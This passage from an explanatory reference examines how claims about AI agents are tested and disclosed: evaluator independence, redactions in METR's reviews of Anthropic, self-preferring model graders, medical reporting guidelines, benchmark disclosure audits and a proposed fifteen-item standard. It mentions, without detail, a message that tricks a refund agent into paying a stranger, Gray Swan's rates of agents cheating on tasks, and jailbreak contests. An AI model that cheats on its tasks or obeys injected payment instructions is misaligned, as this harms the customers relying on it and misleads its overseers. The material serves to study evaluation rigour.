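No report included example questions, a full account of the elicitation, or a clear statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion. The last omission still draws complaints. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk. Graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

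Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave out details. An example question about a weapon could help someone build one, and a description of how testers got past the safeguards could help an attacker get past them too. STREAM lets developers black out parts of an example. It also lets them omit sensitive details if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement about them in the report.

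The same arrangement would work for agents. The refund vendor shouldn't publish the exact message that tricks its agent into paying a stranger, at least until it has fixed the fault. It could give the message to an outside security firm and publish the firm's confirmation that the test was realistic. It has no such reason to withhold the number of runs, the number of failures or the time it spent looking for failures, because those figures wouldn't help a fraudster.

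## Who checks the claim and how independent they are

The refund vendor could pay a consultancy to review its test and then advertise the result as "independently verified". The phrase would be accurate because the consultancy is a separate company, even if it checked only 20 conversations the vendor picked and let the vendor approve its report before publication. A buyer would learn more from the answers to six narrower questions.

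| Question | What control of this step allows | Answer for the refund vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Who built the test? | Choosing tasks that suit the agent | The vendor |
| Who ran it? | Choosing the settings and repeating bad runs | The vendor |
| Who graded it? | Deciding the doubtful cases | The vendor's program; the consultancy checked 20 verdicts |
| Who paid? | Hiring a friendlier reviewer next time | The vendor |
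| Who chose the evidence? | Leaving out the failures | The vendor |
| Who could delay or redact the report? | Burying a bad finding | The vendor |

The consultancy controlled only a small part of the grading. But how much each of the six steps matters depends on the case. If the vendor published its tasks and all 300 transcripts, a competitor could repeat the review, so it would matter much less who had paid for it.

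### OpenAI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, in November 2024. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support for the benchmark.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, gave a fuller account in January 2025, after an online commenter pointed out the note. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Its contract barred Epoch from revealing this until around the launch of o3, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known. Besiroglu said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. He also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

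There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for instance by using it to choose between versions of a model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested an earlier version on an older and smaller set of problems, probably with more computing time, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI's was false.

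Epoch has since published who owns the problems and who can see them, and it now withholds some of the solutions from OpenAI, which makes it possible to check whether access helps. Of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, OpenAI had the solutions to 28 but not to the other 20. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 (18%) and 10 of the 20 (50%). If access had inflated the score, we would expect a higher success rate on the 28. This is much better evidence than a verbal promise, although the two groups are small and may differ in difficulty.

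### METR's work inside Anthropic

By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) involved no payment and far more access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

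Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose these removals to readers, and it listed the subjects it couldn't discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Without that right, readers couldn't have known how much of the conclusion rested on hidden evidence.

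The remaining evidence is fairly imprecise. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well and that the METR team wasn't unanimous. Someone who saw only the public evidence could reasonably doubt that progress had accelerated much.

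Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a plausible reason to withhold them, but he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions but could see only what Anthropic allowed. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed both facts and acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

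METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free model access that the companies provide. Losing a donor would probably hurt it less than losing access to every major developer's models.

METR also compared two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

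The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it understated how close Anthropic was to 2. Only someone with the private version could have found this out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

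The terms of METR's work for Anthropic varied considerably within a few months. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release under an unpaid agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to do serious harm by acting against the company's intentions.

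| Published in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1, Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, plus a few tests by METR | Could review and edit METR's draft | METR approved the final text; the extent of the edits is not public |
| October 20, misalignment review | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part | Redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after feedback |
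| November 5, research acceleration | Internal data and interviews | Could redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

Anthropic had the broadest power over the October review but redacted nothing, whereas in November it had narrower power and used it in a way that kept most of the key evidence from readers. A report therefore needs to disclose both the developer's rights over the text and how the developer used them.

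### Customer quotations and Gray Swan's tracker

Launch announcements for AI models often quote companies that tried the model early. These customers are outsiders, and they usually know their own business well. But the developer decides who gets early access and which remarks to print. Many of the customers also sell products built on the model, so they benefit when it gets good publicity.

If a developer gives 40 companies early access to a model and ten like it, the developer can publish ten accurate, enthusiastic quotations. Telling readers that 40 companies tried the model would help them more than another quotation.

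Gray Swan, an AI security company, gives developers much less control. On its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, it says its researchers write the benchmarks, test each new release and publish every result. They keep the test items private to keep them out of training data, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check the questions or the grading.

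One of the tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan has ties to some of the companies it ranks. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have sponsored its contests, in which members of the public try to break models' safeguards. Anthropic has also reported results from a Gray Swan benchmark in its system cards. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a new contest with $300,000 in prizes for attacks on leading companies' models.

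None of this shows that the ranking is biased, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have worked harder to stop their agents from cheating. But a company that works with Gray Swan could learn what its tests tend to look like and do better on them, without anyone at Gray Swan favouring it. Readers should be able to see such ties beside the ranking.

The same six questions show how differently these four kinds of outside support work.

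| | FrontierMath score for o3 | METR on research acceleration | Customer quotations | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built the test | Epoch AI, for OpenAI | METR chose the methods; Anthropic supplied the index | Often no formal test | Gray Swan |
| Ran it | OpenAI | Anthropic ran the benchmarks; METR analysed the scores | The customer | Gray Swan |
| Graded it | OpenAI, by comparing answers with a key | METR drew the conclusions | The customer | Gray Swan |
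| Paid | OpenAI | METR's donors; Anthropic gave free model access | Usually the customer, sometimes with free early access | Gray Swan, which has had money from some developers |
| Chose the evidence | OpenAI | METR, from what Anthropic would show it | The developer | Gray Swan |
| Could delay or redact | OpenAI, whose contract hid its role until about the launch | Anthropic could redact | The developer | Gray Swan; no developer veto is known |

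The word "independent" could appear in an announcement about any of them.

### What medicine can tell us about sponsors and assessors

In some clinical trials, two assessors judge the same patients, and only one knows who received which treatment. In 2012, Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues published a review of 21 such trials with yes-or-no outcomes, most of which called for some judgement. The assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average (95% interval 4% to 57%).

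They did so by misjudging few patients, typically about 3%. In the refund test, a grader who wrongly passed 3% of the 300 runs would add nine successes and raise the agent's score by 3 points, which is more than many of the leads companies announce.

The size of this bias in ordinary trials is less certain. In 2020, a larger study, MetaBLIND, compared trials with and without blinded assessors across 142 meta-analyses and found no clear average difference. Those trials differed in many other ways, which could have hidden an effect, whereas Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two judgements of the same patients.

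Who funds a study also seems to affect its findings. In a review for Cochrane, updated in 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference, since industry studies did about as well as others on most of them and better on blinding. The difference may come from choices those checks miss, such as comparing the sponsor's drug with a weak rival.

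But *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* found the opposite pattern in 52 failed cancer trials. Spin was 31 percentage points more common in the trials without company funding. The published figures work out to spin in 25 of the 29 trials without company funding and 11 of the 20 with it.

After adjustment, the odds of spin were 5.2 times as high without company funding, but the 95% interval runs from 1.2 to 22.3. The researchers tested more than a dozen possible factors on this small set of trials and present the result as a hypothesis. Spin was also more common when the authors included no data manager or project manager, so larger teams with formal procedures may partly explain why companies' reports had less spin.

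The two findings are compatible because they concern different steps. A sponsor can influence a trial's result by choosing the comparison and the outcome to measure, and researchers have no need to spin a favourable result. The cancer review included only failed trials and measured how frankly researchers wrote about them.

The evidence is a good reason to disclose who funded a test of AI agents and to hide from graders which system produced each attempt. Testers can often do the latter easily by removing the names and shuffling the order, as METR did when it asked maintainers to judge code patches. The percentages don't apply to agents, so it would be wrong to reduce a score by 27% because the developer paid for the test. Readers also can't assume that a university or a nonprofit has described its results fairly.

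### When a model does the grading

A language model can grade thousands of attempts in an afternoon, but like people, it may favour some systems over others. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues compared how language models and people chose between chatbot answers. GPT-4's answers won about 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and an early Claude model's answers won about 25% more often when that model was the judge. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the team had too little data to be sure the effect was real.

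Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found stronger evidence in 2024 by training each model to recognise its own writing. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries. The models they tested are old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result suggests that removing names from the attempts might not be enough to blind a model, because it could still recognise its own style.

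Developers usually check a model grader by measuring how often it agrees with people, but the overall agreement rate can hide favouritism. Suppose a developer's model grades 100 attempts by the developer's own agent and 100 by a rival's, and agrees with human graders on 92 of each. If the grader's eight mistakes on the developer's agent all involve passing bad work, that agent's score rises by eight points. If its eight mistakes on the rival are split evenly between passing bad work and failing good work, the rival's score doesn't change. The developer should therefore report the mistakes separately for each system and in each direction. It could also have another company's model grade the same attempts.

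The problem is more serious when a model judges whether models like itself are safe. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment". Such a review can catch gaps and errors in an argument, and it takes few resources. But it adds little as a second opinion on whether Claude models are trustworthy, because if they were not, the review would be unreliable too.

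### Conditions for outside evaluators

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. This rules out the most obvious conflicts but leaves some doubtful cases, such as Accenture, a consulting firm that is both an evaluator for Anthropic and its business partner, and has trained many of its own staff to use Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it would still prefer its clients to trust Claude.

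The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations that includes METR, has proposed a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. The conditions cover the evaluator's independence, its access to the system, and how openly it can report. A developer might offer more of one in return for less of another. For example, Anthropic would probably not have shown METR its internal training data without the right to redact the report, so stricter rules on openness might have left METR with less to examine. Readers therefore need to know how an evaluation did on each condition separately.

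AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, proposed four levels of assurance in January 2026. The first resembles the better audits done today, in which outsiders examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which AVERI wants the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information and look at how the whole company manages risk. The higher levels involve continuous checks, and an audit at the fourth should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

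These levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high level could still reach an alarming conclusion. METR's access to internal information in its November assessment went well beyond the first level. But the assessment relied on records and interviews that Anthropic provided, and METR neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Such an arrangement probably could not expose a determined deception.

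Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that audits are the most urgent need. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge both the investigators and the company, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly investigator. Cotra has an interest in promoting METR's way of working, but her test applies to METR too, and METR's November report met it only in part.

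Developers can reply that outsiders working from public information lack the access and skill to judge these questions. The acceleration study partly supports them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that if only public models are counted, a single jump with the first Mythos model could explain the scores. Adding scores from unreleased models made a lasting acceleration much more plausible, and only people with access to Anthropic's data could have added them.

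Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can be blunt. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It also criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed the questions. In another review, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a report and assessed Anthropic's decisions about what to redact. But METR was not paid for these reviews, and a few frank reviews can't show how an evaluator would behave if its income depended on the next contract.

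An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this more directly. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment shows that paid auditors can be much more honest when the companies they inspect don't choose or pay them directly, but the team introduced the changes together, so we can't tell which one mattered most.

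Nobody assigns evaluators to AI companies in this way, but the terms on which evaluators work have started to change. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six METR staff would get almost the same access to its internal systems as its own risk-assessment team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. That protects METR's conclusions, but a company without a veto may still be able to redact the evidence behind them.

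Mowshowitz accepts the November redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that the US Congress should demand the full version. A less drastic option would be to let a second group of evaluators examine the same confidential evidence. Two parties seldom publish results on the same question about an AI system. If the second group estimated the acceleration at 1.3 times and METR estimated it at 2, readers would learn how much the estimate depends on the evaluator, without seeing the confidential evidence.

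## What existing checklists require and how far they are followed

Researchers and governments have already published about a dozen disclosure checklists, so the refund vendor doesn't have to write its own. These checklists were written for different readers, however, and a vendor who picks the wrong one could fill in every field and still leave out the baseline.

### Templates for AI tests

The five-field schema by Moghadasi and Ghaderi is the most practical list for describing a single run of an agent.

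| Field | What the report must give |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, subset of tasks, version of the grader |
| Harness | Version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule, exact software environment |
| Model settings | Model name, sampling method, attempts per task, date of the run |
| Cost | Tokens, tool calls, time, dollars |
| Failures | A count for each type, such as refusals, endless loops and timeouts |

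The date matters because a provider can attach an existing model name to a new model. For the software environment, full marks require a digest, a code computed from the environment's contents that changes whenever they do. A version label gets half marks, since maintainers can move the same label to different software. A few dozen lines of code added to the harness can save most of this record after every run, but the schema has no field for the baseline, the plan or the vendor's ties to its reviewers.

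The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, is mainly for people who build benchmarks. Besides validity checks, it includes 13 reporting items. Builders should release the tasks and the harness, guard against contamination, and state which ability the benchmark measures. They should also report baselines and statistical significance, and explain how to interpret the scores. If they can't repair a fault, they should describe what they did about it and estimate how much it changes the results.

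Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, try to avoid giving developers another form to fill in. Their software collects published scores and benchmark descriptions from existing databases and shows readers what is missing. Its framework draws on 52 papers about evaluation and covers a test from its goals to its replication. Each score comes with four signals: whether the record includes the settings needed to rerun the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether it differs from other reports. Each score also has a path showing what it measures. For example, GPT-5's 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. This information is more useful to a buyer comparing products than to a vendor writing a claim.

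Governments have mostly published guidance on running tests, with some advice on reporting. NIST's draft AI 800-2 covers agents as well as language models. Its advice includes quantifying uncertainty and qualifying claims, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. NIST's *New Report* introduces a companion publication on statistics, AI 800-3, and warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks can confuse different notions of performance. The refund vendor would do this if it used its 1.8-point standard error for a claim about refund requests in general. In November 2026, NIST released a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do a task, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, with comments due by February 22.

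AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first best-practice guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in July. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its guidance is a poor choice for a vendor, despite sounding the most authoritative, because it excludes both agent tests and the interpretation of results. Many of its practices also suit agents, but for the topics it excludes, it refers readers to AI 800-2, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and other sources.

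Two of the network's practices would improve almost any agent report. Evaluators who adjust their prompts or scoring during an evaluation should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also check automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample. The network says scoring must be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance.

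The shortest list, *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets five minimum requirements: the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. It recommends a confidence interval for almost every score. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. The post also suggests checking whether two models' intervals overlap, but a paired comparison is a better test when both models answered the same questions.

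The Agentic Benchmark Checklist encourages benchmark builders to release their tasks, while ISED recommends keeping a large share private so that developers can't train on them. The refund vendor could publish 20 of its 100 requests and keep the rest for later tests, but outsiders would have to trust its description of the other 80.

*Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), a prototype for the industry consortium MLCommons, ranks agent products by level, one kind of task at a time. A product must first show that it can do the task, then that it stays within the task. Later levels cover confidential data, user control and unusual situations, then resistance to attack and general reliability.

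The ladder limits the conclusions a vendor can draw, though it isn't a reporting checklist. A vendor could not advertise a refund agent as safe from fraudsters if the agent had reached only the "capable" level. McGregor and colleagues treat failure on a research benchmark as good evidence that an agent can't do a job, and success as much weaker evidence that it can, because the agent may have exploited the benchmark. When they published the ladder in December 2025, no product had definitively qualified for testing at the "capable" level.

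### What the medical guidelines add

CONSORT 2025, the guideline for randomised trials, requires more detail about the comparison itself. For each planned outcome, authors must state what they measured, how they summarised it and at what time point. They must describe the comparison treatment in enough detail for others to repeat it, and list and explain important changes made after the trial began. They must also state where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, and what part the funders played in the design, analysis and reporting.

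Harms have separate items, in which authors explain how they defined and looked for harms and report what happened in each group. For a refund agent, harms would include paying a stranger or revealing a customer's address. The five-field schema wouldn't identify these harms, because its failure types describe how a run went wrong rather than who was harmed. Paying a stranger and paying nobody could both count as "wrong final state". The Agentic Benchmark Checklist comes closer, since it calls for builders to check parts of the system that the agent should have left alone.

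Two medical guidelines deal with AI directly. CONSORT-AI, which Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues published in 2020, adds 14 items for trials of AI systems. These cover the system's version, how it handles poor-quality inputs, the expertise its users need, and an analysis of its errors or a reason for not doing one. TRIPOD-LLM, which Jack Gallifant and colleagues published in 2025, is for studies of language models in healthcare. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, but researchers answer only those that apply to their type of study. It covers details such as the model version and prompts, along with the traditional medical items on funding, conflicts, protocols and registration.

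Neither guideline was written for agents that work through many steps. A report could follow either one quite closely without mentioning the agent's step limit, even though that limit can determine whether the agent finishes a task.

### The templates side by side

In this table, "yes" means the template directly covers that part of a claim, "partly" means it covers a narrower or optional version, and a dash means the part isn't among its main requirements.

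| Template | Plan set in advance | Baseline | Metric | Run conditions | Uncertainty | Validator | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-field schema | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | – | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | Yes |
| Evaluation Cards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
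| International network | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | – |
| ISED post | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MLCommons ladder | – | – | Partly | – | – | Partly | Yes |
| CONSORT 2025 with CONSORT-AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

The AI templates cover the metric and the run conditions most thoroughly, and the plan and the validator least thoroughly. A "yes" on a checklist item can also conceal weak practice. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist requires a suitable baseline, but a vendor could meet that requirement with a rival product it had spent little time setting up. None of the AI templates makes reporting the effort spent on tuning the baseline a main requirement. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a registered plan, but the field was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the database.

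The best choice therefore depends on the job. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is the best starting point for building a benchmark. For studying a language model in a hospital, it is TRIPOD-LLM, or CONSORT-AI if the study is a randomised trial. STREAM covers tests of dangerous abilities, and PREP-Eval covers writing the plan. ISED's five requirements and the five-field record would cover the refund vendor fairly well, but the vendor would have to take the items on plans, comparators and harms from CONSORT.

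### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi used their schema to score eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older tests with fixed questions, such as MMLU. They gave each field 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none, then averaged the fields that applied to get each paper's score.

| Field | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older benchmarks |
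|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers identified its software environment with a digest, and none received any credit for reporting cost. AgentBench had the highest score of the eight, 0.70, partly because it includes a table that counts five ways a run can end. SWE-bench and GAIA had the lowest score, 0.20 each.

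One auditor scored all the papers in a single pass, and some of the decisions look inconsistent. Under the written rule, a paper gets full marks for model settings if it states its sampling method and the number of attempts per task. AgentBench and the SWE-bench paper both state these, but AgentBench got full marks and the SWE-bench paper got half, because it doesn't name the software used to run one of its models. AgentBench doesn't name that either. Giving the SWE-bench paper full marks too would have raised its score from 0.20 to 0.30.

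The cost scores have a similar problem. MBPP, one of the older papers, got full marks for reporting the computing power and carbon emissions of training, while SWE-bench got no marks for reporting its training time. This matters because cost contributes more than any other field to the gap between the two groups.

The harness field, which applies only to agents, slightly raises the agent average, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers it. Without that field, the agent papers average 0.36. Without the cost field as well, the averages are 0.48 for agents and 0.71 for the older tests, so a gap remains even when the most doubtful scores are left out.

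The sample is too small to describe agent research as a whole. The audit lost three of its original 15 papers, partly because their text wasn't accessible. The auditor scored two others from an abstract and the project's online documentation. The papers also introduce benchmarks rather than products. Later reports that use SWE-bench probably describe their harnesses better than the original paper, which tested models without a full agent harness.

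*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 systems built to carry out scientific research and found a similar gap between releasing software and documenting what happened. Twenty of the systems (83%) had public code, but only nine (38%) came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Readers need the execution record to see what the agent did, because the code shows only what it could have done. A second person checked the audit's classifications, and the two raters agreed more on which materials a team had released than on more interpretive questions, such as how autonomous a system was.

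### An audit of about 102,000 published scores

Reuel and colleagues' database holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organizations. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether each included the settings needed to repeat the test.

At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. The limit on the model's output length was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, was missing for 93.9%. For agent benchmarks, the fields for the evaluation plan and its limits were always empty.

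Some of these gaps may come from the database itself. Reuel and colleagues filled it with records from common testing software, scores copied from leaderboards and contributions from other researchers. A developer could have described its settings in a technical report that never reached the database. Some recent models also don't let users set a temperature, so an empty temperature field may not be a reporting failure.

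The same caution applies to the comparison between developers and outsiders. For 180 model-benchmark pairs scored by both, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. Developers may well disclose less, but outsiders may also use standard testing software more often, which saves the settings automatically.

Reuel and colleagues found that the typical benchmark had only three of the 28 expected documentation fields (10.7%). They had matching description cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks in their database, so the typical benchmark had no card. The low figure probably reflects missing cards more than poor documentation by the benchmarks' developers.

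For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, and that party was usually someone other than the model's developer. Developer-only reporting was most common for agent benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%. The main problem is that nobody has repeated most of the tests, so an error by a developer or an outside party could go unnoticed.

When several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Reuel and colleagues also report that 7.2% of all model and benchmark pairs with more than one reporter had a difference that large. This figure is much lower probably because most of those pairs don't have two scores on the same metric to compare. The 51.9% figure is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes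 from a small and unusual part of the database.

Chance could also explain some of the disagreements, because the threshold is the same for every benchmark, even those with few tasks. If the refund agent were run twice on the same 100 requests with nothing changed, the two scores would differ by more than 5 points about one time in five. Other disagreements will have come from the harness or the settings, and the missing fields make it hard to tell which.

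### What a missing field shows

Suppose the refund vendor forgets to publish its step limit. The agent's result is still 65%, and the test may have been excellent, but readers can no longer repeat the test or compare the result fairly with a rival's 67%. A low disclosure score therefore means that readers know too little about a result, but gives them no reason to adjust it up or down.

A fully disclosed result can still be wrong. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, scored 0.50 in the twelve-paper audit, the second-highest score among the agent benchmarks, but Zhu and colleagues found that its grader inflated scores by up to 5.2%. They found this by examining how the grader worked, which an audit of disclosures doesn't do.

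An omission can still be a reason for caution, because vendors have more to gain from leaving out an unflattering detail than a flattering one. A missing price per task might mean that the agent is expensive, or that nobody thought to include the price. The simplest way to find out is to ask the vendor, which can answer in a few minutes if it kept good records. If it can't answer, it may not know exactly what it tested.

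## A proposed disclosure standard, applied to a real announcement

No existing AI checklist covers every part of an agent performance claim. The fifteen items below combine the requirements in those checklists with medicine's requirements on plans, comparators and harms. The selection and wording are this reference's own. No organization has adopted the items, and nobody has tested whether they help readers. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra is the first test case.

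### Fifteen items

The last column shows how the refund vendor could answer for its claim to beat the shop's old chatbot.

| Part | What the developer must state | Failure it guards against | Adequate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 1. When you fixed the main result, the tasks and the number of runs, and what you changed later | Picking the headline after seeing the scores | Plan deposited on 1 March; we fixed a grading error on 9 March and rescored both systems |
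| Plan | 2. How you chose the reported score, and how many runs and settings you tried | Reporting the luckiest run | One setting, three runs per request, all 300 counted |
| System | 3. The model, harness, settings and safeguards you tested | Crediting the model with the harness's work | Version 2.3 at default effort, as customers get it |
| System | 4. Cost and time per task, and any limits | Hiding the price of a win | 30 cents per request; at most twenty steps |
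| Baseline | 5. What you compared the system with, and why | An easy opponent | The scripted chatbot that the shop was using |
| Baseline | 6. Every difference in how you treated the two | An opponent on poor settings | Three weeks of tuning for the agent, none for the chatbot |
| Metric | 7. What counted as a success, and in how many attempts | A generous definition | The right amount of money moved; each attempt counts separately |
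| Metric | 8. What the claim suggests but the metric leaves out, and any tasks you removed | A score that covers less than the claim | Identity checks and politeness; 12 requests not in English |
| Metric | 9. How you checked that the system earned its score | Shortcuts and faulty graders | Doing nothing scores 30%; 9 of 60 successful transcripts lacked an identity check |
| Uncertainty | 10. The number of tasks and runs, and a 95% interval for the difference | Mistaking luck for progress | 100 requests; a lead of 20 points, give or take 13 |
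| Validator | 11. Who built, ran, graded and paid for the test, and who could block the report | Passing off an in-house test as an outside one | We did everything; a consultancy checked 20 verdicts that we picked |
| Validator | 12. How you chose the outsiders you quote, and your ties to them | Quoting only the happy customers | Three shops tried it and one let us quote it; that shop pays half price |
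| Conclusion | 13. Where and when the result applies | Stretching one test to every use | One shop's requests in March; no test with fraudsters |
| Conclusion | 14. Harmful failures, as numbers, and results that point the other way | Leaving out bad news | The agent paid the wrong person in 2 of 300 runs; the shop's staff score 90% |
| Conclusion | 15. Where the records are, and every change to a published figure | Silent revisions | We kept all transcripts and published 20; no changes so far |

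The interval under item 10 treats the two sets of results as separate samples. Comparing them request by request would probably narrow it.

For safety claims, the developer should also report how often the model seemed to recognise the test (item 9). It should give failures and runs as whole numbers, with an upper limit on the failure rate (item 10).

### Headline, table and appendix

Readers can't interpret a score without the harness, the baseline and the metric, so items 3, 5 and 7 belong in the headline sentence. The refund vendor could write, "Our agent, set up as customers get it, handled 65% of test refunds correctly, compared with 45% for the shop's old chatbot." If the two scores come from different harnesses, the vendor has to say so in that sentence. A developer that uses a word like "best" needs to give a date and list what it compared.

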